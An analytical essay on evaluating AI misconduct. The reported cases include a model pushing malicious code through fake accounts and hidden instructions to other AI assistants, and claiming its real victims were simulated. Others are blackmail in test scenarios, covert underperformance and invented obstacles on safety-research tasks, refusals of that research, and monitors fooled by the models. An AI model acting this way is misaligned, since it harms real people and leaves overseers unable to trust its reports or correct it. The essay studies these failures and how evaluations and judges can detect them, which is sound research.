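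In one case that did become public, Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay also matters for the evidence, because a company that finds a case after two months may have deployed a newer model by then.

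### An incident that showed up in the network traffic

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered its own incident when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a hacking test that deliberately allowed internet access. They contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had run the test 122 times with several models, and investigators found that in ten of those runs a model had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5 (21%), which leaves one among the other 79.

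In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The data transfers were valuable evidence because nothing the model wrote about its situation could change them, whereas what it wrote could mislead a monitor that read its reasoning. Measuring the data leaving a building would still miss an attack that sent very little. Using network records and transcripts together is therefore better than having two models read the same transcript, for the same reason that missile-warning crews want both infrared and radar.

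A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the unredacted transcripts, and each organisation published its own analysis. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models, but they analysed the same runs and discussed their findings along the way, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

### Changing the facts and running it again

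A transcript of an attack leaves open whether the model attacked because it misunderstood its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the most serious run:

1. Models on long tasks periodically replace their working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
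2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet access invented the response to each action.
4. They also gave the edited summaries to copies of the model and asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

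After about four edits, Mythos 5's output stated more than half the time that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. With a section prohibiting attacks, it attacked in three of 25 replays. Because there were so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Simple ignorance is a poor explanation for the attacks, since the model could state the relevant fact when asked and attacked anyway. Other models showed the same gap to a lesser degree. Six of the seven the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

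The replays also started from a selected moment, after the model had already prepared the malicious code. The model attacked every time from that point, which is consistent with its acting out of bounds in only nine of 43 complete runs. An estimate of how often the model attacks in general has to come from complete runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, from which Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless errors would probably have supported both conclusions. The researchers drew up the list themselves, so they could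 have overlooked bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, although they report seeing no clearly invalid ones.

Anthropic had run similar replays of its own incidents, which revealed differences between cases that looked much alike in writing. Mythos 5 carried on when edits made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to proceed.

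An unreleased research model had looked the most responsible of the three because it stopped as soon as it identified the internet as real. In most replays, however, it kept attacking. Someone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated the model's restraint.

Anthropic also gave individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to interpret those results as signs of a real system. This is close to an ideal check for motivated reasoning, because the same model judges the same evidence without a task to finish. Measurements of the model's internal activity added less evidence, since they only "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state indicated.

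### When a model notices the test

A replay becomes less useful when the model recognises it as one. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that researchers might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they noticed the evaluation.

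Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a dangerous model would attack in half of the tests it mistakes for real use, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. It will pass 90% of the time. If a safe model passes 99% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.91 as evidence of danger, which hardly changes an estimate of the risk. If the dangerous model never recognised a test, the ratio would be 0.51. Running a recognisable test a hundred times doesn't help much, just as it doesn't help much to photograph the same camouflage net repeatedly by satellite.

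A model that suspects it is in a test or simulation may behave better or worse as a result. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. A model that thinks researchers are judging its conduct has a reason to behave well. In 2026, however, Mythos 5 wrote that its victims were simulated, which gave it an excuse to attack. Counting every remark about a test or simulation as "awareness" would combine these opposite effects. The difference in blackmail rates may also not be due to the model's stated belief alone, because the researchers did not decide which runs it would call real, and whatever led it to say so may have affected its behaviour too.

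In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios as tests. Anthropic says it does not trust the tests to represent real extreme situations, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the model's system card (the safety document published with a model). Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

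On balance, evaluators should count a failure even when the model has noticed the test, and give little weight to a pass in the same circumstances. One could reasonably object that a model that correctly recognises a simulation has harmed nobody, just as a soldier who fires blanks in an exercise has not shown a willingness to shoot civilians. But this comparison holds only if the model can tell a simulation from reality, as the soldier can tell blanks from live rounds. Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real people, so the same statement in a test is not much reassurance.

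Access to a model's internals may help evaluators see how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Intelligence services have no comparable way to make an opponent unaware of satellite surveillance. Suppression is crude, though, because it may also interfere with other things the model does.

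### What one transcript can prove

A year before the incident, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers were reading too much into striking transcripts. They compared research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language.

In that research, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been identifying the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace ran a project to teach sign language to another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and initially thought Nim was forming sentences. After studying video recordings, he concluded in 1979 that Nim was largely imitating signs his teachers had just made.

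Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in research on AI scheming. Many claims rested on anecdotes, and experiments often lacked a control condition to show what the model would do without the supposed cause. They also thought the theory was so vague that it was unclear what evidence would count against it, and that researchers described models as wanting or pretending things when the results supported only a plainer description.

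The best reply is that one good case can prove that something is possible. Nobody disputes that Mythos 5 put malicious software on PyPI, whereas Terrace doubted that Nim had made any sentences. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic defends its case studies as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", which let developers go on to measure similar failures. This is a convincing defence of anecdotes as leads. But anecdotes don't show how common the behaviour is, because a search of 481 million transcripts will turn up some very strange ones even if they are rare.

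Researchers have also answered part of the criticism by adding controls. Anthropic's first study with its auditing tool Petri, in 2025, tested whether models would report an employer's misconduct to outsiders. In some versions the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Models sometimes reported it anyway, which suggests that they were partly responding to the kind of story they were in. Without the harmless versions, the reporting would have looked like conscience. The replays of the 2026 incidents also have controls, because researchers could compare edited and unedited versions.

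The criticism of language has had less effect. AISI says its evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", but it defines the phrase by what appears in the text, as reasoning that wrongly concludes an approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. Anthropic went further and called the conduct in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty". That may fairly describe creating fake accounts to deceive a maintainer. It is harder to support for the model's statements that the maintainer was simulated, because the evidence that the model knew otherwise is mixed.

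### How auditing tools check their judges

Much of this research now runs on tools that use models in every role. With Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, researchers describe a situation in a few sentences. An "auditor" model then simulates the users and the tool results, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. AISI used its own version of Petri as the simulator in its replays.

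The judge is a detection program, so its scores need the same tests as a detector's flags. The most direct test is to compare them with human scores. For the December 2025 release of Bloom, a related tool that measures a single behaviour, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models acting as judge. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the model and the humans put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75.

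That is good agreement for 40 transcripts, but a judge can rank them well and still be too harsh or too lenient overall. If Anthropic counts everything above 7 out of 10 as misconduct, it needs to know how often the judge and a person agree on whether a transcript scores above 7. Forty transcripts are also too few to confirm the very low false-alarm rate that a search for rare behaviour needs.

Bloom's developers also tested it on models they had instructed to behave oddly, so they knew the faults in advance. The tool distinguished the odd model from an ordinary one for nine of ten behaviours. For the tenth, a manual check found that the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often. Like planting known cases in a reviewer's queue, this method supplies the ground truth that ordinary transcripts lack. Detecting a planted fault is probably easier than finding one nobody put there, particularly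 if the model also produces plausible reasons for what it does.

The transcript of the PyPI incident fooled a monitor, which suggests that a judge should also be tested on transcripts in which the model argues at length, and wrongly, that nothing is real. Developers could give the judge two versions of each transcript, one with the reasoning and one with only the actions. If its score for the same actions falls sharply when the reasoning is included, the judge is grading the model's excuse rather than what the model did.

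Publishing the judge's instructions helps outsiders understand what its scores mean. The appendix to a pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025) covers the auditor's prompt, the judge's prompt and the starting instructions. The same issue arises in AISI's replays, where a classifier found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. If the classifier missed brief or oddly phrased worries, the true shares would be higher.

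### When the model does worse work on safety

All this assumes that the models doing the searching and judging are performing as well as they can. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did not. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

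The lower rate went along with signs of ethical doubt in the model. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. But researchers can't learn from a poor attempt, as they can from a refusal, that the work is not done. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

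Earlier results had been more encouraging. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of them, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research. The two studies tested different models, so they do not contradict each other, but the November result shows that the April finding did not extend to GPT-6 Astra.

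The main danger in a machine search is that underperformance makes an empty result less informative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a safety monitor has a serious flaw. A model trying its best would find the flaw 80% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 8%. If its chance of success dropped in the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra's completion rate, which fell from 16 to 10, it would find the flaw only 50% of the time. The probability of a flaw after an empty result would then be about 18%, but the researcher, who sees the same clean report, would still estimate it at 8%.

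OpenAI measured coding work, so nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would also be worse at reading transcripts. That is plausible, since the failures Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog include agents hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Analysts in an ordinary agency may be careless or biased, but they seldom belong to the group they are investigating, as an AI system investigating other AI systems does.

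Researchers can also use OpenAI's matched tasks as a check, by giving a model the same problem under several descriptions, including some faults whose answers are already known, and comparing the results. Staff suspicion and a controlled comparison revealed what monitors reading individual runs had mostly let through. Researchers would have to repeat the check with each new model, because two successive OpenAI models differed so much.

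### Low risk and a weak case

The evidence eventually has to support a decision about whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophe from misaligned models was unlikely. Its argument includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

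In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

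In the terms of Directive 203, the two organisations gave similar likelihoods with different analytic confidence. The disagreement may look academic while the answer is the same, but it determines how long the answer will last. Treat the risk as the product of three probabilities, with invented numbers:

| | Current model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is seriously misaligned | 20% | 20% |
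| It could cause a catastrophe, if misaligned | 0.1% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The risk rises a hundredfold even though the model's alignment has not changed. If researchers could show that the chance of serious misalignment was 1% rather than 20%, the risk from the more capable model would be 1 in 2,000. An argument from limited capability that is sound in July can therefore be useless for the next model, whereas good evidence about alignment would carry over at least in part.

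Recent experience supports METR's doubts about the methods. Anthropic's claim about unnoticed misalignment rests partly on its alignment assessment, but the company conceded in September that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the PyPI incident revealed. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught, and that the company paused access to the model.

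Anthropic could answer that its argument does not depend on any one test. The report also draws on experience with earlier models, on models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, and on a study of how Anthropic trained the models in question. But if a model behaves well because it notices when it is being tested, that could weaken both the assessment and the experience with earlier models, which rests partly on similar tests. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch gaps in the reasoning but adds little independent evidence about whether Claude is misaligned.

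METR's own review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, although it redacted nothing. The internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would therefore probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

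METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning threshold is supposed to prompt precautions while the risk is still low.
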